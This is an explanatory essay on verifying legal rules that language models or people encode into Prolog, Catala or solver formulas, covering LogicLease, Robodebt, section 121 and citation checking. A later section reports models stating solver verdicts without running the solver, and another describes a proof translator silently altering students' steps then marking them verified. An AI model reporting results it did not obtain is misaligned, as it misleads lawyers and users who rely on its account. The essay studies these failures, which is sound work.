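A round-trip check tests the translation itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that turns a formula back into ordinary language, formalizes that text again and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. In one set of 144 software requirements, the formulas matched for 135 at first and for all 144 after one round of repair. The check detects an unstable translation but may miss a wrong one. If the first formula for section 12 left out the exception for unpaid rent, the text written from it would too, and the two formulas would match.

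*FOL-Proof* (2026) avoids this problem by deriving possible readings from the original sentence with fixed linguistic rules. It certifies a model's formula if the formula is equivalent to at least one of these readings, and abstains if the comparison is inconclusive. A formula for an ambiguous provision could still pass by matching a reading that no court would accept.

Companies have begun to sell related tools. Amazon's AI platform, Bedrock, offers "Automated Reasoning checks", which use formal rules that a model has translated from ordinary documents, according to *VERAFI* (2025).

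### Asking the user to confirm the facts

All of these methods can miss a fact that the model consistently misreads, though the user might notice the error at once. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that software cannot fully replace the user here because only the user knows what they meant, so no automatic test can establish that a formula captures it. This reasoning applies well to the facts of a case but less well to a statute, since Ana has no special knowledge of what the legislature meant.

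Before the program runs, the system could show Ana a short list: "You paid Ben $900. Your tenancy has ended. You do not owe rent." The list has to include the last item because the program will treat it as true by default, even though it contains no such fact. Ana could then correct an omission that two extractions had shared. Checking the list would also take her a minute or two, whereas she would have to look for a lawyer if the system declined to answer.

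The wording matters because a user can share the model's misreading of a legal term. Alice might well confirm that she is the head of her household, but her answer would expose the mistake if the system asked whether she was married and filing her own return. Some users will also approve the list without reading it, and a tenant who is behind on rent has a reason not to mention the debt.

Nobody seems to have measured how many extraction errors users would catch. In Gann and Gertz's test, the model that played the user answered from a complete description, but real users may have forgotten when they paid or may misunderstand the question. Ana can confirm when she texted Ben, but not whether her notice was reasonable.

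## Whether the encoded rules say what the law says

Even if Ana confirms every fact in her case, the program may still apply the wrong rule to those facts. A second extraction doesn't help, because both runs use the same rule. A wrong rule harms every tenant it applies to, rather than just one as a misread letter does, and each of them gets a valid derivation. Wrong rules were the main cause of failure when models encoded housing law for *DeonticBench*.

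Finding a wrong rule requires comparing the program with the law itself. New York publishes enough of its housing law to make that comparison in the case of David, the disabled tenant in LogicLease's printed example.

### Checking David's answer

According to LogicLease, David's landlord cannot lawfully evict him from his rent-stabilised apartment in Albany to live there herself. Sehgal and Liu describe the system as covering New York State's full landlord-tenant framework, but its query leaves out rent stabilisation, which they consider part of the reason David is protected.

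Albany does not appear to have had any rent-stabilised apartments. Under New York State's *Emergency Tenant Protection Act* (1974), a city can stabilise rents only after declaring a housing emergency, which requires a vacancy rate of 5% or less among the relevant apartments. The City of Albany's *Rental Vacancy Study* (2024) found that 390 of the 4,701 apartments in eligible buildings (8.3%) were available, and concluded that this was too high for an emergency. The study dates from October 2024, the month Sehgal and Liu presented LogicLease. City & State (2024) still listed rent stabilisation in Albany as "pending" in a June 2025 update. Four buildings in the city, with 752 apartments, are under rent control, which is a separate system.

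If we accept the description of David's apartment anyway, the answer matches official guidance. According to the New York State Division of Housing and Community Renewal's *Special Rights of Disabled Persons* (2015), an owner who wants to move in cannot evict a disabled tenant from a rent-stabilised apartment outside New York City. Inside the city, the owner can do so after providing an equivalent or better apartment nearby at the same or a lower rent. A New York appeals court enforced this condition in *Nestor v. Britt* (2012), barring an owner-use case because the landlords had not met it. A lawyer would also have to check for changes since the 2015 fact sheet.

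LogicLease's query includes neither the city nor any offer of another apartment. Suppose a landlord in Brooklyn has offered a disabled tenant a better apartment next door at the same rent. Her case would produce the same four values as David's, so she would read the same sentence, which would be wrong in her case.

The value `disabled` is also too broad. For this protection, the fact sheet requires an impairment that is expected to be permanent and prevents the tenant from doing any substantial paid work. A wheelchair user with a full-time job would not qualify, but a model would probably still extract `disabled`. In a case published by New York Courts, a couple's protection depended on whether the wife's hearing loss and diabetes met the definition.

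David may have had protection under a different law. In July 2024 Albany's mayor signed a local law adopting the state's "good cause" eviction rules (WAMC, *Albany’s “good cause” eviction law is signed by mayor*, 2024). Those rules let a landlord recover an apartment for her own use, but not if a disabled person lives there (New York State Senate, *Grounds for removal of tenants*, 2024). They cover apartments that are not already rent-stabilised or rent-controlled (LawHelpNY). But Albany exempts landlords who own only one apartment. If Ms Johnson owned only David's apartment, neither this law nor rent stabilisation would stop her from taking it back when his lease ended.

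| Apartment | May an owner who wants to move in evict a qualifying disabled tenant? |
|---|---|
| Rent-stabilised, New York City | Only after providing an equivalent apartment |
| Rent-stabilised, elsewhere in the state | No |
| Rent-controlled | No |
| Albany, under the good cause rules | No |
| Albany, exempt from those rules and otherwise unregulated | These laws do not prevent it after the lease ends |

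LogicLease would print "unlawful" in all five situations. It may lack these distinctions because its rules come from a guide for tenants, the New York State Attorney General's *Tenants' Rights*. An earlier edition of the guide warns that areas with rent regulation may have special rules.

### Robodebt

A wrong rule does far more damage when a government applies it to everyone. Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. Any encoded rule can fail the way Robodebt did, although Robodebt used neither a language model nor Prolog.

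The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It then treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight. If the average was more than the person had reported while on benefits, and they could not produce records to correct it, the system calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earned nothing for 13 fortnights while she received benefits, then found a job and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The system would average her annual income of $26,000 over the whole year and calculate that she had earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, so she had to repay some of them. But the law based each payment on what she actually earned in that fortnight, and it did not authorise the agency to use an average instead.

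The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and later agreed to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The software's arithmetic was correct and it followed its specification, which called for averaging. Only a comparison of the specification with the statute would have revealed the error.

### Three encodings of the same Copyright Act

Robodebt's averaging rule was clearly wrong, but a provision often has several defensible encodings. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes an older view of encoding as literal translation, which recent research has begun to question. If encoding were literal translation, trained people who encoded the same text should produce much the same program.

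In an Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in a language designed for legal rules. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or study. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for key terms, then each worked alone on three other sections. The experimenters counted how many terms and rules each pair of encoders shared. They counted again after tidying the code, for example by putting all names in the same format and tense.

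| | Shared terms | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4.3% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Week 2 | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on terms seems to have helped a lot, although the two weeks covered different sections and three people are a very small sample. Even in the best case, fewer than 40% of the rules matched.

These figures overstate the disagreement about the law. One encoder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, and both programs would give the same answers. But some of the differences concerned legal meaning. One person combined "research or study" into a single term, even though an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act also lists factors that "shall" be considered in deciding whether copying for research is fair, and one of the three did not encode them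 as obligations. Vague words and non-exhaustive lists of examples in the Act also caused difficulties.

It would be more informative to count the cases that two encodings decide differently, as Vernie and Grabmair did for programs written by models. This matters in practice because agencies and companies often encode the same law separately. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) lists inconsistent implementation as one result and warns that governments could lose control of the legal logic behind their own digital decisions.

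### Two readings of section 121

Sometimes encoders disagree because the statute supports two readings. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) used GPT models and Prolog to examine a known example in section 121 of the US tax code. The section exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home, or $500,000 for a married couple who meet its conditions. The main condition is two years of ownership and residence. People who sell early for certain reasons, such as a new job, get a proportionate share of the exemption. For couples, the section reduces one of the two limits, "whichever is applicable", but does not specify which applies when only one spouse meets the two-year test.

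In the paper's example, a husband has lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell a year later because her workplace has changed. He meets the two-year test, but she has lived there for only 12 of the required 24 months.

- If each spouse has a separate limit, the couple can exempt $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000.
- If her 12 months reduce the joint limit, they can exempt 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000.

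Yadamsuren and colleagues' description of the example gives a joint limit of $500,000, but their program returns $250,000. The statute does not specify how to combine the spouses' periods, so either figure is possible. Using the husband's longer period gives $500,000, while averaging the two periods to 18 months gives $375,000, the same as the spouses' separate limits added together.

GPT-4o wrote the first Prolog version. GPT-5 then helped compare a refined version with an encoding by Sarah Lawsky, the tax scholar who had identified the inconsistency. This exposed four errors:

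- The program contained only the reading with separate limits.
- It reduced the exemption according to the time a person had lived in the home, but the statute uses the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exemption even for people who had met the two-year test.
- It let one spouse's history satisfy the conditions for both.

The corrected program then varied the facts to find where the readings differ. When it changed only the time since one spouse last used the exemption, the readings gave different results for 1 to 23 months and the same result from 24 months on.

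People had already identified the two readings of the ambiguity and put both into the Prolog program. The program then worked out which taxpayers the ambiguity affects, which would be useful to someone drafting a law. GPT-4o recognised the ambiguity in only one of three prompts, the one that quoted "whichever is applicable", and adding the Prolog rules did not improve this. The four errors were found by comparison with a careful human encoding, which would not exist for a new statute.

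The US tax agency had already settled the question with a regulation that adds the spouses' separate limits. A program based only on the statute could adopt the joint limit and give this couple $125,000 too little, and a lawyer who compared it with section 121 might find nothing wrong. An encoder therefore has to include the regulations and court decisions that determine what a statute means.

### Keeping the program parallel to the law

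Reviewers can find such omissions more easily if the program has the same structure as its legal sources, with one rule for each provision and exceptions in the same places. The two rules on rent-stabilised apartments could look like this:

```
:- dynamic regime/2, qualifying_disability/1,
           equivalent_home_provided/1.

% Rent-stabilised, New York City
owner_use_barred(Tenant) :-
    regime(Tenant, stabilised_nyc),
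    qualifying_disability(Tenant),
    \+ equivalent_home_provided(Tenant).

% Rent-stabilised, elsewhere in the state
owner_use_barred(Tenant) :-
    regime(Tenant, stabilised_elsewhere),
    qualifying_disability(Tenant).
```

A lawyer can compare each rule with the matching sentence of the fact sheet and see that only the first has an exception. If the state changes the rule for New York City, a programmer has to edit only the matching rule in the program. *Closing the Loop* proposes automating part of this check by rewarding a model when the rules and exceptions in its code follow the statute's sections, but a program with the right structure can still contain the wrong condition.

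Catala, the language that Boven and colleagues used for Dutch insolvency law, supports this kind of review. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each provision followed by its code. A lawyer and a programmer work through the file together. The lawyer explains what a provision means, and the programmer asks about anything the code needs but the text leaves open, such as whether an "equivalent" apartment must have the same number of rooms. The lawyer can then look for a regulation or decision that answers the question, or mark it as unsettled.

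*Closing the Loop* reports that work with Catala helped uncover a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits. The software departed from the legislature's intent on fine distinctions that people noticed only when they formalised the rules.

Catala also makes the programmer set the priority between rules that could conflict. This prevents the engine from applying one by accident, but it can hide an ambiguity. A pair encoding section 121 would have to choose one reading, and later users would not know that another existed unless the pair recorded it.

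### Decided cases and changing law

Court decisions provide test cases that the encoders did not invent. A tester enters the facts the court found, runs the program and compares the result with the judgment. A test based on *Nestor v. Britt* would describe a disabled tenant of a rent-stabilised apartment in New York City whose landlord wants to move in and has not offered equivalent housing. The correct result is that the landlord cannot evict the tenant.

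LogicLease would pass this test, even though its rule omits the condition that decided the case. To expose the error, the tester has to add a second case in which the landlord does provide an equivalent apartment. Few landlords who comply would end up in court over the requirement, so decided cases alone may never test the omitted condition. Nor can an encoder always ask a judge to approve a rule in advance. Australian courts, for example, rule only on actual disputes.

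A program that was correct last year may also be wrong now if the law has been amended. The programmer can address this by giving every rule a start and end date, as with DACL's contract clauses, so that the engine applies the version in force on the day of the relevant event, such as a landlord's notice. After each amendment, the programmer reruns the old test cases to check that answers about earlier events have not changed.

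The legislature has scheduled the repeal of the good cause rules for 15 June 2034. Other changes are harder to record. Albany passed its own good cause law in 2021, but it did not survive legal challenges, according to City & State. A repealed rule usually still governs earlier events, but a rule that a court strikes down may never have been valid, so a lawyer has to decide which dates to enter.

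A program can become outdated even when no rule has changed, because a municipality's status can change. The village of Nyack adopted rent stabilisation in November 2023 and withdrew in January 2024 after concluding that its vacancy study was inaccurate, according to Albany's study. Kingston's status depended on which vacancy rate counted. A study found a rate of 7.04% in the regulated buildings, above the 5% limit, but the city council relied on a citywide rate of 4.55% and overrode the mayor's veto in January 2026 (The Real Deal's *Kingston mayor's rent stabilization veto overridden* (2026)). A statewide program would need a dated record for every municipality, and someone would have to decide what to enter during a dispute like Kingston's.

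### Translating the code back into English

Back-translation lets lawyers check encoded rules without reading Prolog, which many of them cannot do. A model receives the code for one provision, but not the provision's text, and describes in plain English what the code requires. A lawyer or a second model compares this description with the provision. If they differ in meaning, the programmer corrects the code and repeats the check.

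This method compares the code with the original text, unlike the round-trip check on software requirements. If the code for section 12 left out unpaid rent, the back-translation would be "A landlord must return the deposit when the tenancy ends." A lawyer comparing that sentence with section 12(2) would notice the missing exception. *Closing the Loop* proposes a similar comparison with the source text to score translations during training, but does not test it.

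The names in the code can mislead the model that describes it. A rule named `qualifying_disability` might check only whether a tenant uses a wheelchair, but the model could still write "the tenant has a qualifying disability". A model that recognises the statute may also describe what the statute requires instead of what the code does. Replacing the names with neutral labels such as `p1` makes the model rely on the logic, although a person then has to check separately what each label stands for.

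Back-translation also cannot show that the encoders chose the wrong source. LogicLease's rules could match the tenants' guide perfectly and still omit the condition that applies in New York City.

### When an encoding is faithful enough

Before relying on a tenancy program, a housing agency should test its rules separately from fact extraction, with people entering the facts by hand. Lawyers who have not worked on the program should write the test cases from the statutes, regulations and court decisions, without seeing the code. For each condition in the law, they should write two cases that differ only in whether it holds. LogicLease would fail such a test if one case included the offer of a flat to the Brooklyn tenant and the other did not, because both cases produce the same query.

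These pairs would cover rare conditions but would not show how often the program is wrong in practice. To measure that, the agency would need to have two lawyers independently decide a random sample of its closed cases. Where the lawyers disagreed about the law, the program should report the question as open. If the program handled 598 cases without a mistake, the agency could be 95% confident that the program's error rate on similar cases was below 0.5%.

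Another lawyer should take the same test for comparison, but an equally low error rate would not make the program equally safe, because one wrong rule could affect every disabled tenant in New York City, while a lawyer's mistakes are likely to affect different tenants. The agency should therefore trace each of the program's mistakes to the rule that caused it, correct the rule and repeat the test with new cases.

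A second team should also encode the law independently. A solver could then search for facts on which the two programs give different answers, much as Yadamsuren and colleagues did with the two readings of section 121, and lawyers could decide which program is right. This could find errors that the written cases miss, but not mistakes that both teams made. The agency would have to test the changed rules after every amendment.

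## What a citation and a proof trace establish

Ana will see only an answer, a citation such as "section 12(1)" and perhaps a proof trace, even if an agency has tested its rules carefully. She or her lawyer must use these to decide whether to rely on the answer.

### Four questions about a citation

A reader can ask four separate questions about a citation:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
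- Does it apply to the facts of this case?
- Did the system use it to reach the conclusion?

Looking up a citation can settle whether its source exists. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), all 21 models scored below 7 out of 100 when they had to recall the right authority from memory. On tasks of this kind, 20 of the 21 named a specific but wrong or barely relevant authority more than 94% of the time.

It is much harder to check whether a source supports the claim. A US public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case that does not support that answer.

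*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can detect such errors. Verma took genuine citations from US court opinions and briefs and either substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number. The models received the passage and the text of the cited page. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic.

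Stricter checking also produces false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages and rejected 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and rejected 4%. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from briefs and had GPT-5 search for them over many steps. It found 84.4% of the errors with an F1 of 55.0%, so only about 41% of its warnings were right.

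A source can exist and support the claim but still not apply to the case. New York does have a rule that protects disabled tenants from owner-use evictions, but it does not protect a Brooklyn tenant whose landlord has provided an equivalent apartment.

Finally, the system may not have used the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a supporting document. The citation is correct, but the answer did not come from it. A lawyer who checks the cited section in such a case learns nothing about the grounds on which the model relied.

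*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a way to expose such citations. A small model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still available. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citations for 9% to 15% of the model's claims moved to the passage with the copied words. On a fourth set, based on web pages, only 3% did. All the models they tested had about seven billion parameters, so the rates for frontier models could be quite different.

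### What a label on a rule answers

In Ana's program, the citation is a label that a programmer attached to a rule. It answers the four questions to different degrees.

| Question | What the label "section 12(1)" establishes |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A programmer typed this name, and someone can check it once for every future case |
| Does it support the claim? | Nothing until a lawyer compares the encoded rule with the statute |
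| Does it apply to these facts? | The extracted facts meet the encoded conditions, but the facts may be wrong |
| Did the system use it? | Yes, because the engine returns this label only when this rule produces the answer |

The label is also incomplete. Ana's answer depends on section 12(2) as well, because the engine could reach that answer only if it failed to prove that she owed rent. A lawyer who read only the cited provision would not learn that unpaid rent could change the result.

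### LogicLease's nine statements

Sehgal and Liu write that LogicLease cites specific laws and gives clear, step-by-step reasoning, but the output they print for David, the disabled tenant in Albany, does neither. It contains nine general statements and a one-line verdict, and it names no statute and gives no section number.

The statements cover these points:

1. A lease protects a tenant from eviction while it runs, as long as nobody violates the lease or local law.
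2. A landlord must give formal notice before going to court for possession.
3. A landlord can start eviction proceedings over unpaid rent or serious lease violations.
4. The landlord of a rent-regulated apartment may need approval from the state housing agency.
5. Tenants should not ignore legal papers.
6. A lawful eviction requires a court proceeding and a judgment.
7. A landlord may not evict a tenant unlawfully or by force.
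8. A tenant can recover triple damages after an unlawful eviction.
9. Additional rules protect certain groups.

Only the last item is obviously connected to the verdict that David's landlord cannot evict him to move in herself, and it does not identify the groups or the rules. The third item concerns unpaid rent, which is not an issue in his case, and the fifth is practical advice. A tenant could easily mistake this background information for nine reasons for the verdict.

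Since the output names no source, David cannot look one up, let alone check whether it supports the verdict.

Sehgal and Liu could fix much of this by changing the stored text. The sentence attached to the rule could state that an owner who wants to move in cannot evict a qualifying disabled tenant from a rent-stabilised apartment outside New York City, and cite the state's fact sheet. The Brooklyn tenant might then notice that the rule does not cover her, even though the program misapplied it.

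### Checking quotations before display

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets a language model cite sources but checks the citations first. Its main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a dispute over who owned a baseball. An engine works from formal facts, assumptions and rules, and labels each conclusion as accepted, rejected or undecided. One rule is that Popov normally had full control of the ball if he testified that he did, and another cancels it because his testimony was inconsistent. The engine accepts, for example, that both men have a legitimate claim to the ball, but rejects that Popov has possession.

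Users can also ask a language model about the case. The model answers from the engine's results and a set of stored documents: the court's ruling, a law review article, a Wikipedia article and a blog commentary. Before an answer appears, the server checks that every cited document is in the collection and that every quotation matches the passages it gave the model. If the draft fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the user sees a short notice instead.

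This check would stop invented sources and quotations, including the ones in the Delaware brief, but it cannot show that a genuine quotation supports the sentence next to it. A passage from the ruling may summarise an argument that the judge later rejected, and a blog commentary is not a legal authority.

The engine draws its conclusions only from the formal facts, assumptions and rules, not from the quotations. The documents serve as context for the language model. Even an exact quotation from the ruling therefore doesn't show that the encoded rules match it.

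Bowers and colleagues use templates to turn the engine's results into sentences on the main display, so the model cannot change the results there. In the chat, the model restates the results in its own words. A model must report every result correctly in repeated tests before the service offers it, but the check on each live answer covers only citations and quotations.

### What a proof trace adds

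A model that answers directly can write out reasoning that looks much like a proof, but it may have reached its answer in some other way and written the steps to fit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written reasoning often reflected rules of thumb instead of logical inference.

A proof trace records the steps that did produce the answer. For Ana, it could look like this:

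```
Ben must return $900 to Ana             [section 12(1)]
    Ana paid Ben a deposit of $900      [extracted fact]
    Ana's tenancy has ended             [extracted fact]
    No proof that Ben may keep it       [section 12(2)]
        No fact that Ana owes rent      [assumed by default]
```

Each indented line supports the one above it. Anyone with the program and the facts can run the query again and get the same result. If they delete the fact that the tenancy has ended, the conclusion no longer follows. A reader learns much less by deleting a sentence from a model's explanation, because the answer may never have depended on that sentence.

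The last two lines record a search that failed. A builder who stored only the successful steps would leave these lines out, and the reader would not see that the answer assumes Ana owes no rent.

However, a trace can be valid and still rest on an invented premise, such as Alice's wrong filing status. If Ana had written that she was moving out next month and the model had recorded her tenancy as over, her trace would look the same.

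In *FÆRDXEL* (2024), an expert system for Danish traffic law, users can click through an explanation until they reach a fact of the case. The explanation stops there because the fact is an input. If a language model extracted the facts, the explanation doesn't cover the extraction, where a mistake is likely.

The builder can add to the trace the sentence from which the model took each fact. Ana or her lawyer would then see "I am moving out next month" next to "Ana's tenancy has ended". Something similar already exists for rules. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes execution logs that link each definition the program used to its place in the statute.

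### Contract clauses with missing premises

Wang and colleagues' strict relabelling of ContractNLI shows how often a legal conclusion needs a premise missing from the text. They labelled a statement entailed if it had to be true whenever the contract clause was true, contradicted if the two could not both be true, and neutral otherwise.

For example, one clause allows a recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The paired statement forbids the recipient to use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. The statement follows from the clause only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, although the two sound alike.

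The stricter test changed 109 labels: 71 from entailed to neutral, 18 from contradicted to neutral, 14 from neutral to entailed, and six in other ways. The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but its totals add up to 500, so the share of labels that changed is either about 27% or about 22%.

Two annotators using the strict definition agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. The annotators disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, especially when a clause was long.

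For some statements, Wang and colleagues then added variants that no longer needed the missing assumption, which brought the set to 610 examples. The table gives the full results for the five models and four methods: a plain prompt, a structured prompt, translation into formulas with the model determining what followed, and translation into formulas with Z3 determining what followed.

| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Model decides from formulas | Z3 decides from formulas |
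|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

A system that always answered "neutral" would score 48%, more than Z3 scored with DeepSeek's or Llama's formulas. Faulty code explains part of these low scores. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid, but none of Claude's were.

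Claude's lead over Z3 is less certain than the table suggests. The paper breaks down the wrong answers by type, and for Claude these add up to about 20% when the model decides and 12% when Z3 does. On those figures, Z3 would have scored 88%, higher than Claude. Invalid programs can't account for the discrepancy, because none remained, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The breakdown does suggest that Z3 produces fewer unsupported claims. Claude wrongly classified a neutral statement as entailed in 20.3% of all examples with the plain prompt, in 8.9% when it reasoned over the formulas, and in 3.9% when Z3 decided. For three of the other four models, Z3 also made this mistake less often than the model did when reasoning over its own formulas. The exception was GPT-OSS, at 8.2% for Z3 and 7.4% for the model.

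### A solver's verdict without a solver

When deciding from the formulas, the models were instructed to classify each pair by running the solver. They often reported that a statement was entailed or contradicted without running anything, although Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen if invalid programs are excluded.

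The prompt partly invited this by asking a model for a solver's result, and the reported verdict could be correct. But a lawyer who reads that a solver has proved a claim will reasonably assume that the formulas contain everything the proof needs. If the model has filled a gap, the lawyer gets no warning that an assumption is missing.

Models also missed conclusions that the formulas did support. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude, Z3 correctly found that a statement was entailed or contradicted, but the model did not. Wang and colleagues call this implicit constraint blindness and attribute it to conditions buried inside a formula. For instance, a formula might state a duty that covers every copy of a document, and the model might overlook "every".

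A builder can prevent both failures by ensuring that the solver runs and that its output reaches the reader unaltered. Ordinary software, not the language model, should call the solver, store the exact input and output, and insert the verdict into a fixed sentence. If the solver returns "neutral" or fails, the reader should see that result.

### "Return any and all materials"

Running the solver doesn't help if the model has added premises in translation. One clause in the study requires either party, if requested, to "return any and all materials" within a certain number of days. The paired statement is that the receiving party may keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying it. The model's translation added permissions, return obligations and survival clauses (terms under which duties continue after an agreement ends), none of which are in the clause.

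A simplified version shows how additions like these can determine the verdict:

1. The clause alone creates a duty to return materials. No formula connects that duty with what a party may keep, so Z3 returns "neutral".
2. Suppose the translation adds that all confidential information counts as materials and that a party may keep nothing it has to return. Once someone has requested the materials, the statement is contradicted.
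3. Suppose it instead adds that confidentiality duties continue after the return because the recipient may keep some information. The statement is now entailed.

All three results are logically valid. A lawyer might accept the additions in step 2 as a fair reading of the contract, but only if she knows about them. The trace should therefore show the contract wording behind each premise and mark any premise that has none.

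When the verdict is "neutral", Wang and colleagues propose computing the smallest set of assumptions that would change it and showing that set to a lawyer. For this clause, the system could ask her whether a duty to return all materials also forbids keeping copies. According to Wang and Gilpin, a yes would confirm a background rule that the contract leaves unstated, while a no would mean that the contract does leave the question open. They also suggest that a long or complicated set of assumptions would indicate a difficult question of interpretation.

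The lawyer would then not have to list all the relevant background law in advance. But the smallest assumption that makes any statement follow is the statement itself, so a builder has to restrict which assumptions the system may propose. If a model writes the list of allowed assumptions, it may omit the one the conclusion depends on. Neither paper tests the proposal with lawyers.

### Whether readers find the errors

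A proof trace protects readers only if they notice its errors. No published study appears to have tested whether lawyers or lay users find errors by reading a legal program's proof trace. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI tools, lists tests of hallucinations, commercial research tools, law professors' preferences and citation checking, but none of traces. The developers of FÆRDXEL presented their system to legal experts, who were sceptical at first and then enthusiastic, but their enthusiasm doesn't show that they could find a mistake in its explanations.

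The nearest legal evidence comes from a study of Catala, a programming language that places code beside the text of the law. Merigoux and colleagues took an encoding of part of section 121, the US tax rule on home sales, replaced a "≤" with a "≥", and showed it to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction, ten minutes of reading and 15 minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said. Only two of those seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after such a short session, but the other five were ready to certify a faulty rule. The students were also reading the rules themselves rather than the trace of a case.

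*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, checks them and restates each step in ordinary mathematical language. The translation sometimes silently corrected a student's mistake because Lean would not accept the statement otherwise. The system could then mark a step as verified even though the student had written something different.

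Guo and colleagues asked 23 students, step by step, whether the restatement matched what they had meant. The students agreed with experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps. They missed three mistranslations, usually because the system had marked the step in green as verified and they were concentrating on the steps with error messages.

Reading the Lean code helped much less. Twenty of the 23 students said it gave them no further information they needed. The other three found the comments in the code useful. One discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, and another found that the system had used the final conclusion to prove a step.

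This is a reason to show people a plain restatement of the program's assumptions. However, the students had studied the relevant mathematics, and the researchers prompted them to check every step. Ana hasn't studied tenancy law, and nobody will prompt her unless the system does.

Formal-looking output may discourage people from checking it. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice attributed to either a human or an expert system. People considered the expert system more objective and rational even when the arguments were the same. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules, which look roughly like a Prolog trace. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) found that 36 of 71 people agreed with an expert system's incorrect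 advice every time. Those 36 reported less mental effort and remembered less of the material than the others.

These experiments are old, but research on newer systems suggests the same conclusion. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that users may over-rely on symbolic output because it looks formal.

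According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out alone. Ana's five-line trace probably meets this condition, but a tax calculation with dozens of steps may not. Adding detail may not help. In *How much logical structure is helpful in content-based argumentation software*, Colen, Cnossen and Verheij found that people performed better when shown the logical structure of legal material, but found no evidence that an extensive diagram worked better than a simplified one.

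*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less blindly on a system if they have to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. This is a reason to ask Ana whether she has moved out and owes rent before showing her the extracted facts or the $900, instead of giving her a finished list to confirm. If her answers differed from the extracted facts, the system could show her the relevant sentences from her letter so that she can say which version is right.
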